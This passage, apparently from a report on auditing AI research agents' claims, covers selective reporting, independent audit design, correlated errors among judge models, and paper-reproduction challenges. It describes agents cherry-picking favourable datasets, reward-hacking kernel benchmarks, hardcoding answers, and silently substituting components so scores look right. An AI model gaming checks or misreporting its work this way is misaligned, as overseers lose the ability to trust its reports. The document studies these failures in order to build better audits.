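1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 0.945

where 1, 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways to win none, one or two of the ten. An agent that reports only its wins can therefore almost always show three wins out of three. If it had named those three datasets in advance, the chance of winning all three would have been one in eight.

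Reporting every dataset solves the selection problem, but a majority of wins can still be luck. If A is no better than B, it will still win at least 12 of 20 datasets about 25% of the time. The probability of doing at least as well by luck drops below 5% only at 15 wins, and a method that truly wins on three datasets in four would reach 15 only about 62% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each win, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that McElfresh and colleagues used, usually needs fewer datasets.

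Requiring agents to report more datasets doesn't help if they can still choose which ones. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) proves that an agent can make a worthless method look significantly better even if it must report nearly half of the datasets it tried. Suppose the differences between methods A and B vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent reports the best 20 of 40. The average reported difference will be about 0.8, but an ordinary test on 20 datasets requires an average of only 1.645/√20, or about 0.37, for significance.

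An auditor could correct for this by estimating how large the average of the best 20 would be by chance. Komiyama and Maehara point out that this requires knowing how many datasets the author tried, which readers of a human's paper rarely know. An agent's complete logs would supply the number. The correction also makes modest real gains hard to detect.

They prefer to have an inspector draw datasets at random and test whether the reported gains are significantly larger than the gains on those datasets. In their demonstration, boosted trees beat logistic regression on average across 66 datasets, but reporting only the five most favourable to logistic regression made it look significantly better (p ≈ 0.003). An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the biased selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. This bias was large, and an inspector using only five datasets would often miss a subtler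 one.

### Widening claims about language-model agents

Agents now claim to have improved other agents, and these improvements may depend on the language model as well as the tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Weco AI let one of their agents rewrite another's code for eight days. The first agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score on hidden data from 0.703 to 0.778. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had improved the score the agent could see, so testing on hidden data often changed the decision.

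But selecting the best of 99 noisy scores on the same hidden data can by itself produce an apparent gain. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the first and final versions on four benchmarks not used in the selection. They also included an agent their company had developed by hand over two years.

| Benchmark | First version | Final version | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests), rating | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
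| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests), percentile as a fraction | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code), % improvement | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting), gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final version beats the first on all four benchmarks, so the selection was not just luck. It clearly beats the hand-built agent only on ALE-Bench. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench could be due to chance, and the weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

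The final version also improved on the first with two stronger language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But with Fable 5 on MLE-Bench, the difference was within one standard error, which is too small to support a claim of improvement for that combination.

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, so researchers may be tempted to use only some of the tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) measured how well the ranking of agents on a subset agrees with their ranking on the whole benchmark, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Agreement was usually high for random subsets, but in the worst case it fell to −0.19 on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks had a worst case of 0.56. Very easy and very hard tasks add little to the ranking because most agents get the same result on them.

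### Changed conditions of use

A method can also do well on every dataset and still fail in use. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. Agents tried to speed up kernels that a benchmark timed in isolation. The researchers then used the new kernels in training three kinds of neural network.

A kernel counted as a failure if it was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup or crashed inside training. The first version of the agent failed on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network, and the final version on 32%. The hand-built agent failed on 39%.

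Srikanth and colleagues call these failures reward hacking, but they define them only by outcome. A kernel might fail because the agent exploited the timer, or because it tuned the kernel in good faith to an input size that training doesn't use. For an auditor, a speedup claim meant to apply to training fails in either case. The falling rate is also hard to interpret alone, because an agent that never sped up a kernel would have no failures.

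An auditor has to decide exactly which result should carry over to the new test. For example, a kernel that doubles the speed of an operation shortens training by only 5% if that operation takes a tenth of the training time. The auditor should therefore time the operation inside training if the claim is about the kernel, and time the whole run if the claim is about training.

### Whether widening tests a claim nobody made

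If an agent claims only that A beats B on one company's email, and A loses on another company's, the agent can fairly object that the auditor has refuted a claim it didn't make. Dehghani and colleagues also caution that averaging over many tasks favours models that do reasonably well on all of them, although a user may want one that is excellent at a single task. McElfresh and colleagues found regular patterns in where different methods do well. TabPFN, for example, had the best average rank on the 57 smallest datasets.

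The objection doesn't apply to new splits or to a properly matched fresh test set. A filter is useful only if it works on emails beyond the 100 already labeled, so even the narrowest useful claim covers new emails from the same source. A failure on either test therefore counts against the claim as stated.

The objection to tests on further datasets or under changed conditions is right about the narrow claim on D, but it doesn't justify a broader one. If the agent writes in its summary that A is "a better spam filter", it has claimed more than results on D can support. The auditor can reasonably give separate verdicts on D and on the wider scope, and a loss on another company's email should affect only the second.

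An agent could still evade this by defining the scope after seeing its results. With enough datasets, it can always find some description, such as "short emails with few links", that fits the ones where A happened to win. The auditor therefore needs a rule for choosing the data:

1. The agent states the scope before the audit, including the type and size of data, the language and the conditions of use. If it states none, the auditor tests only new data from D's source and limits the verdict to that source.
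2. The auditor lists all the available datasets that fit the scope, and sets aside any that the agent used while developing A or choosing the scope. It counts near-duplicates as one dataset.
3. If there are too many to run, the auditor divides them into groups by size and by difficulty for existing methods, and draws at random from each group. *SELECTOR* (2022) gives a reason to draw from several collections, having found that comparisons of optimization algorithms changed from one standard suite to another.
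4. Before running anything, the auditor adds the list to the locked protocol file, together with the test for a significant gain and the treatment of crashes.
5. The auditor retunes A, B and the trivial baselines on each dataset with equal budgets, and reports all the results, including the losses.

An auditor should count a crash as a loss for A, unless the auditor's own installation caused it. Leaving out the datasets where A crashes would make A look better than it is. McElfresh and colleagues could exclude 78 datasets from their main ranking because they were comparing algorithms in general, whereas the auditor is judging whether A works for the stated scope.

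If A wins on 12 of 20 datasets chosen this way, the auditor should return "undecided" on the wider claim, unless the sizes of the wins are enough to decide it. If A wins on 17, the auditor can certify a gain across the stated scope and list the three datasets where A lost.

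## Building an independent audit pipeline

An agent could run all three steps on its own claim and still mislead readers by choosing baselines, datasets and thresholds that favor the claim. The auditor therefore has to be separate from the claimant (the agent and the people who run it) in four respects.

| Separation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Interests | The auditor gains nothing from either verdict |
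| Model | A different language model does the auditor's reading and judging |
| Data | The auditor tests on data that the claimant has not seen |
| Timing | The auditor fixes its plan before anyone sees the audit's results |

A claimant can pass an audit without faking anything by starting many audits and publishing only the one that goes well, just as it can report only the datasets where its method won. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit procedure for research agents, the Discovery Certification Protocol, that guards against this. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for errors, even if nobody completes it. An independent authority holds the hidden test data and anchors the records before the run, which would expose missing runs, a substituted model or altered evidence.

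An auditor can also have an interest in rejecting a claim, for example if it works for a competitor.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

If a model overlooks an error in its own work, it will probably overlook the same error as an auditor. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers from six models, including themselves, in a fresh session without knowing which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard each error was to spot.

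Switching to a different model solves only part of the problem, because models also favour others that make similar mistakes. To measure similarity, researchers have to correct for chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by luck alone. The usual correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

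so two such models that agree on 91% of questions have a similarity of 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine models then marked other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was more accurate on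 the multiple-choice version of the questions.

An auditor model from a different company may still make errors similar to those of the agent it audits. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points to this rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, sharing a company or a basic design added 7 to 8 points each. More accurate models had more similar errors on both leaderboards, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. An auditor that uses the best available model may therefore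 make errors more similar to those of the best research agents.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other.

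Repeating a check catches more errors only if the repeats don't all miss the same ones. If an auditor misses 30% of errors, three checks will miss only 2.7% if the misses are independent, but still 30% if the auditor misses the same errors each time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically and concludes that an auditor's miss rate has to be measured on the claimant's own errors, since the auditor may be better at catching errors from other sources.

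The evidence closest to a real audit is weaker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of code and documentation containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the pieces plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Planted errors also differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself.

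These results support using a different model for the auditor, but they more strongly support relying on a model's judgement as little as possible. A correctly installed training run gives about the same score whichever model launched it. Shared blind spots matter most when the auditor reads code or chooses baselines. If neither model proposes a strong older method, the audit will omit it, which is another reason to have a person approve the list of baselines.

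### Hidden data and a fixed plan

The auditor needs data that the claimant has not seen, because a program can have answers typed into its code, as Codex's program for recognising Quran verses did. Even hidden data become less reliable with reuse, because an agent that learns the score of every version it submits can keep the one that scores highest. The auditor should therefore limit resubmissions, return a verdict without the exact score, or draw new data each time.

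In an audit of an agent's analysis of dry bean measurements, Ning and colleagues changed the rules after seeing the scores. One of the 96 agents taking part in the audit had created an extra file in a reserved folder, so the verdict under the original rules was "inconclusive". The researchers decided that such a file was harmless, and the verdict became a pass. The change was reasonable, because the file held only public information and the protected records were intact. But many other changes would also have looked reasonable, and people are more likely to look for them when a verdict disappoints. The researchers reported both verdicts and labelled the pass exploratory.

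In another of their audits, part of the verdict changed from inconclusive to pass after they fixed an error in the checking program without changing the rule itself. Claimants have an interest in describing a rule change as a bug fix, so someone other than the claimant should approve both rule changes and bug fixes.

### The pipeline, followed with one claim

Suppose an agent develops a metric-learning loss for image search and reports that "our loss improves image retrieval by two points". The claim and its numbers are made up to show how an auditor would handle it.

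To extract the claim, the auditor's software records the method (the new loss), the baseline (the triplet loss), the data (bird photographs) and the training time (equal for both). The metric is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour has the right class, and the reported scores are 68.0 and 66.0. The agent claimed an improvement in image retrieval generally but tested only birds, so the auditor splits the claim into a narrow one about birds and a wider one. The agent states the wider claim's scope as photographs of objects in at least 50 classes. The agent confirms these entries so that it can't later object that the auditor tested the wrong claim.

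To check the record, the auditor rescores the saved models and gets 68.0 and 66.0. The logs show that the agent tried 40 settings for the new loss but only one for the triplet loss. The code also uses more varied image crops for the new loss, which the paper doesn't mention. The auditor reports the omission and continues, because the scores are real. If the code had not contained the new loss, the audit would have ended here.

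The auditor now locks its protocol. It specifies the same cropping and starting network for every method, 50 random settings each, ten final runs, the baselines and the further datasets. It also sets one point as the smallest gain that counts. The verdict will depend on the 95% confidence interval for the gain:

- supported, if the whole interval is at one point or above
- refuted, if the whole interval is below one point
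- inconclusive (the "undecided" of the earlier procedures), if the interval includes values on both sides

The auditor runs two trivial baselines on the validation data. The starting network with no further training scores 50%, and an ordinary classifier, whose embeddings are used for the search, scores 65%. The new loss scores 69%, so it passes a test that takes little work and could have shown it was worthless. If the classifier had won, the auditor would still have tuned the new loss before rejecting it.

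The auditor retunes strong baselines, giving the triplet loss and the contrastive loss the same tuning budget as the new loss. The new loss is the triplet loss with an added term, so the triplet run also shows the results without that term.

| Method | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Triplet loss, as the agent ran it | 66.0 |
| Triplet loss, with varied cropping | 67.2 |
| Triplet loss, with varied cropping and tuning | 67.7 |
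| Contrastive loss, with varied cropping and tuning | 67.9 |
| New loss, with varied cropping and tuning | 68.0 |

The gain over the triplet loss is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7, so the auditor refutes the claim about birds. Cropping accounts for 1.2 of the original two points, and tuning for 0.5.

A loss that adds almost nothing on bird images could still help on other data, as some losses did in Musgrave and colleagues' study. The auditor therefore picks 12 datasets at random from those that fit the stated scope and that the agent has not used, and retunes the methods on each. The new loss performs better on eight, with an average gain of 0.6 points and an interval from −0.2 to 1.4.

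**Issuing the verdict.** The narrow claim is refuted and the wider one is inconclusive. The auditor should publish the reason for each verdict and what would settle the wider claim. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of datasets, so if the average gain stayed at 0.6, about 50 datasets would be enough to refute the wider claim. Until someone tests that many, the agent can't present "inconclusive" as mild support.

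### Running the claimant's code

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of the first two stages of this pipeline. The system extracts a paper's main claims, splits broad ones into narrower ones, compares them with related papers, and runs the released code. It then labels each claim as supported, partially supported, in conflict or inconclusive, and leaves the decision on the paper to human reviewers.

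If the code fails, FactReview makes up to three rounds of repairs. It may only fix problems like missing packages, wrong paths and launch commands. It may not change the model, loss, data or evaluation, so that it doesn't accidentally test a different method. On 20 papers with available code, it obtained usable evidence for 11 without repairs and 13 with them, and it verified 79 of the 96 claims that the code could test. Without the evidence from running code, 17% of its labels would have changed.

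The benchmark behind these results contains too few false claims to measure how well FactReview catches them. Human annotators found 463 major claims in 35 papers but marked only 0.6%, about three, as conflicting with the evidence. FactReview covered 84% of the annotated claims, so an auditor using it would need the claimant to confirm that the list of claims was complete.

For the new loss, FactReview would probably rerun the agent's code, get 68.0 and 66.0, and accept the two-point difference. Its instructions require an ablation or controlled experiment before it fully supports a claim about what caused a gain, so it could rate "our loss caused the improvement" as only "partially supported". But FactReview would not run the triplet loss with better cropping. Its "baseline checks" component compares files and values and doesn't retrain baselines.

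### Making the claimant keep records

An auditor's work is easier if the claimant has kept the right records. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCIENTIST, a research agent that must satisfy a written contract at each stage. The contract lists the inputs, permitted operations and required outputs, and a separate checker inspects the files before the agent can move on. The code must include an off switch for every component of the new method, and the plan must include one ablation run per component.

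In a traffic-forecasting project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing model, Graph WaveNet. Its first attempt replaced the model instead and did worse, and later versions restored it. An ablation then showed that a new filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, so the agent replaced the filter. Many papers would have left out these steps and reported only the final score.

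Wang and colleagues compared the records of XCIENTIST and three other research agents on three tasks. They checked whether the cited literature, the code and the experiments supported each claim. Depending on the task and the kind of check, 3.6% to 16.7% of XCIENTIST's claims conflicted with the evidence or could not be verified. The range for the other agents was 10% to 100%.

Most of the difference came from missing records. A language model later searched more widely for evidence on the other agents' 172 unverifiable records. It found support for 113 and a conflict in 34, and the remaining 25 stayed unresolved. A missing record therefore more often indicates poor record-keeping than a false claim, but the auditor has to do extra work to find out which. XCIENTIST's developers ran this comparison themselves, after the projects were over and with a language model as judge. Human reviewers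 who could look for further evidence kept 14 of the 20 labels they checked.

XCIENTIST runs baselines and ablations, but its contracts don't set an equal tuning budget for the baseline. In a project on memory for language-model agents, the score rose from a baseline of 0.306 to 0.391. The developers had tested successive versions on the same set of questions, so some of that gain may come from choosing the version that scored best on them.

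### Testing whether the experiments were needed

The Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether an agent could have reached its score without running its experiments. Before the agent starts, the claimant registers the task, model, starting information, budget, baseline and statistical rules. The audit then has three gates:

1. The agent's result must beat the registered baseline on hidden data. The lower confidence bound on the gain has to reach the smallest useful gain, which is the same test the auditor applied to the new loss.
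2. Fresh agents with the same model, budget and starting information try to match the result. They receive every web page the first agent saw, but not its history, and they can't take new measurements. If any of them gets within a small tolerance of the original score, by any valid method, the claim fails.
3. An optional gate starts pairs of agents from the same saved point. One agent in each pair receives true experimental results and the other receives messages without measurements, to test whether the feedback improves the outcome.

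If no fresh agent succeeds at the second gate, success may still be possible but rare. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. Then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α, the accepted risk of error, and solving for p gives an upper bound on the chance of success:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.01 and 96 failures in 96 attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 0.0468. The protocol's threshold in these audits was 0.05, and meeting it takes at least 90 failures in a row.

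The registered plan has to include the number of attempts because the verdict can depend on it. If each agent's true chance of success is 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62% with 96 agents and 98% with 384. A claimant would therefore prefer the smallest audit that the threshold allows.

Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to two real datasets, one on yacht hulls and one on radar signals. Four on/off choices gave 16 versions of a data-analysis program. The agent started with the results for two versions, measured eight more and predicted the other six. The audit scored how accurately the agent's 16 values showed the effect of each choice, with 1 as a perfect score. The table compares the agent with the best of 96 fresh agents, and with a trivial method that uses the eight measurements and fills the six gaps with the average of the two known values.

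| Dataset | Agent | Best fresh agent | Trivial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.768 | 0.464 | 0.299 |
| Radar | 0.655 | 0.417 | 0.426 |

No fresh agent came within the tolerance of 0.05, so both claims passed the first two gates. The optional third gate was inconclusive for both.

The trivial method would also have passed the first gate, which required a gain of only 0.20 over the baseline. It would have failed the second gate, because the best fresh agent beat it on the yacht data and came within 0.01 of it on the radar data. The second gate therefore partly substitutes for a trivial baseline. But the fresh agents' failure to match the full result is not surprising, because they lacked the eight measurements, which went directly into the scored table.

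The tasks were also small, and the bound applies only to one DeepSeek model with one budget. The 45 control trials on each dataset tested only whether an agent could copy a marker and submit a file, so they don't show that the fresh agents were good at searching for solutions. The researchers ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates.

The claim about the new loss could fail the protocol if a fresh agent happened to combine the triplet loss with varied cropping and a sensible margin, which would score about 67.7. If no agent did, the claim would pass, because the first gate compares the new loss with the registered baseline of 66.0. A pass would show that the experiments probably mattered, but perhaps only by helping the agent find good settings.

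### What the designs leave out

| Design | Record check | Common protocol | Trivial baselines | Dataset widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | Yes | No | No | No |
| XCIENTIST | Yes, within the claimant's own system | Partly: baseline and ablation runs without equal tuning | No | No: the claimant's side chooses the benchmarks |
| Discovery Certification Protocol | Yes | No | Partly: agents that can't run experiments | No |

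None of the designs retunes a strong baseline or tests a claim on datasets an auditor has chosen, but they combine well for the rest of the pipeline. An auditor could extract claims and repair code as FactReview does, require XCIENTIST's off switches, and register a plan as the Discovery Certification Protocol does. The auditor would still have to add equal tuning and tests on a wider range of datasets, which take most of the training runs.

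### Who could run the audits

A conference can require code and logs with every submission, and it has little stake in any single paper. The AAAI-26 pilot of AI-written reviews shows that a conference can run software on thousands of papers. But claims reach a conference after the experiments are over, so it can't register the agent's run in advance, though it can still lock its own audit plan. Retraining models also takes far more computing than writing a review, so a conference would probably have to audit only a sample of papers.

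An AI laboratory has the logs and computers needed for an audit and can register a run before it starts, but it can also have a stake in the result. Weco AI, for example, used separate data for the final tests of its rewritten research agent, but it was still judging its own product. A separate internal team would help, provided that its managers don't depend on the result.

An outside body can also separate the interests, as Epoch AI did when its evaluators recalculated the agents' gains in InnovationEval. Epoch had set that task itself, but an outside auditor of a company's internal research would need access to the company's code and logs.

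The laboratory could register the run and keep the logs, while an outside auditor approves the baselines, holds the test data and issues the verdict. A conference could then ask for that verdict with the paper. If the laboratory both chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Laboratories could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random.

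## How reliably agents can carry out the checks

Assigning auditors at random would remove one reason for leniency, but an honest auditor can still pass an illusory gain (a miss) or reject a real one (a false alarm). People need to know both error rates for comparison checks, but the largest recent tests of agents measured something easier, which is whether an agent can reproduce a paper's reported results.

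In an early test of this kind, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents replicate 20 papers from the 2024 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, writing all the code from scratch. Language models graded the work against a rubric of about 8,300 items. *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the best agent's score as 21.0%. Human experts, who attempted only some of the papers, scored 41.4%. The 21% is a poor guide to what an auditor could do now, because those agents date from early 2025 and an auditor would normally have the original code.

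### The ICML 2026 challenge

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a much larger test with alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. They invited people to have coding agents try to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Contestants published a logbook for each paper they worked on, with the commands, outputs and findings for each major claim. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 contestants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

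| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Paper fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

Abid's total of 35,908 claims averages 5.3 per logbook, close to the average for the two leading contestants, so it probably includes each claim once for every team that tested it. Many claims remained inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were small-scale.

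A language model called the Logbook Judge read the logbooks and issued the verdicts. Hugging Face awarded two points for each claim that a contestant fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale, and nothing otherwise. Rewarding confirmation and refutation equally is sensible because it gives contestants no reason to favor the paper's claims. But contestants also earned nothing for honestly reporting that a claim was undecided. The two leading contestants received inconclusive verdicts on only 26 of nearly 3,900 claims, though they may also have picked papers that were easy to settle.

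These counts for the leaders come from a reader who rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files and replied to a post by ProCreations, the second-place contestant. According to this unofficial count, the same model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook and marked 405 claims, across 240 papers, as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. At least one verdict on each of those claims must be wrong, unless the claim is too vague to be true or false. There could be many more mistakes, since two teams that agree can both be wrong.

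According to the reply, one conflict arose because two contestants tested different conditions. A mathematical result in one paper covers values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3, at 60 widths, and found that the result fails there. Another contestant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, at three widths, and attributed a near miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its verdict. An auditor can avoid this by listing the conditions to test in the locked protocol, including those where the claim is most likely to fail.

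Contestants were especially likely to disagree about falsifications. ProCreations recorded 267 claims as false, but another contestant had recorded 142 of them as verified in a logbook. Abid also reports that later review disproved some of the claimed falsifications. Others held up, including findings that a theorem about robustness was flawed and that a paper's loss function differed between its theory and its code. Some of the papers' authors have begun corrections.

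A falsified claim may also matter little. In the ProCreations logbook *Falsification logbook*, the contestant rejected all six claims of a paper on reasoning in language models by doing arithmetic on the paper's tables, without querying any model. The paper states that scores on one group of tasks drop by 45% as the tasks get harder, but its data give 35%. This is a useful record check, but the smaller drop still supports the paper's general point.

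### Tests at reduced scale

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for the contestants' agents, required at least one substantial run for every empirical claim where feasible. An agent could use a toy set-up only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and had to label it as a toy and explain what prevented the real run.

Some toy tests had almost no bearing on the claim being tested. PipeSD is a system for running language models more efficiently by splitting the work between a data centre and a nearby device. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested it by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve ten mathematics problems, twice each. The model got 70% right, and the contestant estimated that this would earn four toy-scale points. The accuracy of a different model on ten problems can't show whether PipeSD saves time.

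The rules also let a contestant replace an expensive commercial model with an open one of similar quality and still count the result as a full reproduction, as long as the model was not the paper's contribution. This is reasonable for a contest on a budget, but in an audit the substitution could change the verdict, because some gains, like the one from random rewards, appear only on some models. An auditor that substitutes a model should name the substitute in the verdict and leave the claim about the original model undecided.

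### An audit of the top papers

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran its own agents on the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks from 23,918 submissions. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that 104 of the papers came with code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only 8. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and 8 but counts them out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. On either count, SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one paper in ten.

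SAI's agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, but the other claims aren't necessarily false. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had cut short or could not fit on its hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. A large part of the shortfall therefore came from the limits of the audit. The rest reflects a mix of wrong claims, broken software, missing files and possible mistakes by SAI's agents, and the published percentages don't separate these causes.

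In some cases the paper was clearly at fault. One claimed that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters were trained. Four other papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

An auditor of agents' claims can require the claimant to submit working software and data with the claim, whereas SAI could use only what the researchers had chosen to release. This should reduce failed installations, but not the mistakes an auditor makes once the code runs.

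### When an agent gets a different number

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read Paper Write Code*, had agents re-implement the analysis code of published social science papers and measured how closely the results agreed with the published ones. For the three best agents, the new estimate of an effect had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time.

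The sign matters for an auditor because "A beats B" is a claim about the sign of a difference. An agent that gets the sign wrong on even one sound result in ten will reject many real gains. The 85% doesn't directly give that error rate, because some disagreements may come from errors in the original papers, and small effects change sign easily.

Kohler and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 did better with the OpenCode scaffold than with two others, because with OpenCode it processed far more text, which made it more expensive to run. An auditor's error rates therefore depend on its scaffold and budget as well as its model, and anyone who changes one of these needs to measure the rates again.

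An apparently perfect score can be even harder to interpret. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a workflow that turns each selected claim into a target and lets the agent finish only when saved evidence passes a set of checks. In twelve runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 targets. But across repeated runs, they divided the papers into targets differently, varied in how close they came to the published numbers, and used different rules for accepting evidence. An agent that chooses its own rule can match a target by choosing a loose one. Because every target matched, the test also can't show what the workflow would do with a false claim.

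### How checking agents go wrong

Agents often change the experiment when it is hard to run. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers and found that only 13 were free of such shortcuts. The paper's system, ABE-Ralph, first writes a contract listing the method's required parts, the data, the baselines and the metric, then checks the finished work against it. The table lists the five kinds of fault, and a single run could have several. The last column is an inference about audits.

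| Fault | Runs | Example | Likely effect on a comparison check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent ran one of three configurations and skipped the baselines | No basis for a verdict |
| Silently changed protocol | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version | Favours whichever method was left intact |
| Substituted component | 5 | The agent replaced a text generator with a lookup of exact matches | Passes a method that never ran |
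| Run too small | 4 | Simple networks beat U-Net, reversing the paper's conclusion | Rejects a real gain |
| Mislabelled result | 2 | The scores were right, but the checking software did not recognise their names | Rejects a sound rerun |

Incomplete experiments occurred in 16 of the 17 faulty runs. An auditor can catch most of these with little effort by comparing the planned runs with the logs. The substituted text generator is more dangerous because its scores looked right. A run counted as clean if it passed ABE-Ralph's own checks, so the 13 clean runs would include any with shortcuts that those checks missed.

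Small runs can understate or overstate a method's advantage. In these reproductions, they hid advantages that the papers had reported at full size, whereas Wen and colleagues found that small models exaggerated optimizer speedups. An auditor that can only do small runs should therefore limit its verdict to that size, whichever method performs better.

Yu and colleagues restrict how an agent may respond to a crash. If a program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink each image from 256 to 64 pixels across. FactReview's repair rules follow the same principle. An auditor has to apply the rule to both the baseline and the method compared with it, since shrinking only the baseline's images could make the other method look better.

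They also switched off each of ABE-Ralph's three checks in turn. The full system had an average quality score of 44.2. The score fell by 0.7 points without the check on the final numbers, by 1.6 without the check on the code's structure, and by 5.5 without the check on whether the code and logs follow the paper's logic. The score covers the general quality of a reproduction, so the drops don't measure how many faults each check detects. But they are consistent with the examples, in which plausible numbers came from the wrong experiment.

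Agents do better when they can compare their output with a trusted original. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which researchers used agents to update scientific programs. One rewritten program gave the same answer as the original on more than 99.8% of test inputs. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. An auditing agent can similarly compare a reproduced baseline with its published score, but it has no such reference when it tunes the baseline further, because nobody knows in advance what the tuned score should be.

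### Checks that only read

Agents that only read a paper and its code can find faults with few false alarms. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran a system called AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had code it could retrieve. An agent compared each paper with its code, and the system then tried to refute the findings in a separate pass. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper.

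Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10.0% to be incorrect or trivial. The 1.7% error rate is low for a single finding, but papers have several, and if errors are independent, a paper with seven findings has about one chance in nine of receiving at least one that is incorrect. An auditor that rejected a claim because of any single finding would therefore raise far more false alarms than the 1.7% rate implies.

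Other systems are less precise. 程 describes a paper checker based on GPT-5 that looked only for objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas. About 83.2% of the errors it reported were real, and it missed roughly 40% of the real ones in each pass. It reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. If 83.2% of the reported errors were real across all the papers, about 0.8 of the errors reported in an average paper were false.

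Neither system can decide whether a gain is real. Almost every paper has some error or mismatch, so an auditor who rejected papers for having one would reject nearly all of them. The auditor needs to know whether the mismatch changes the difference between A and B, and finding out usually takes another run.

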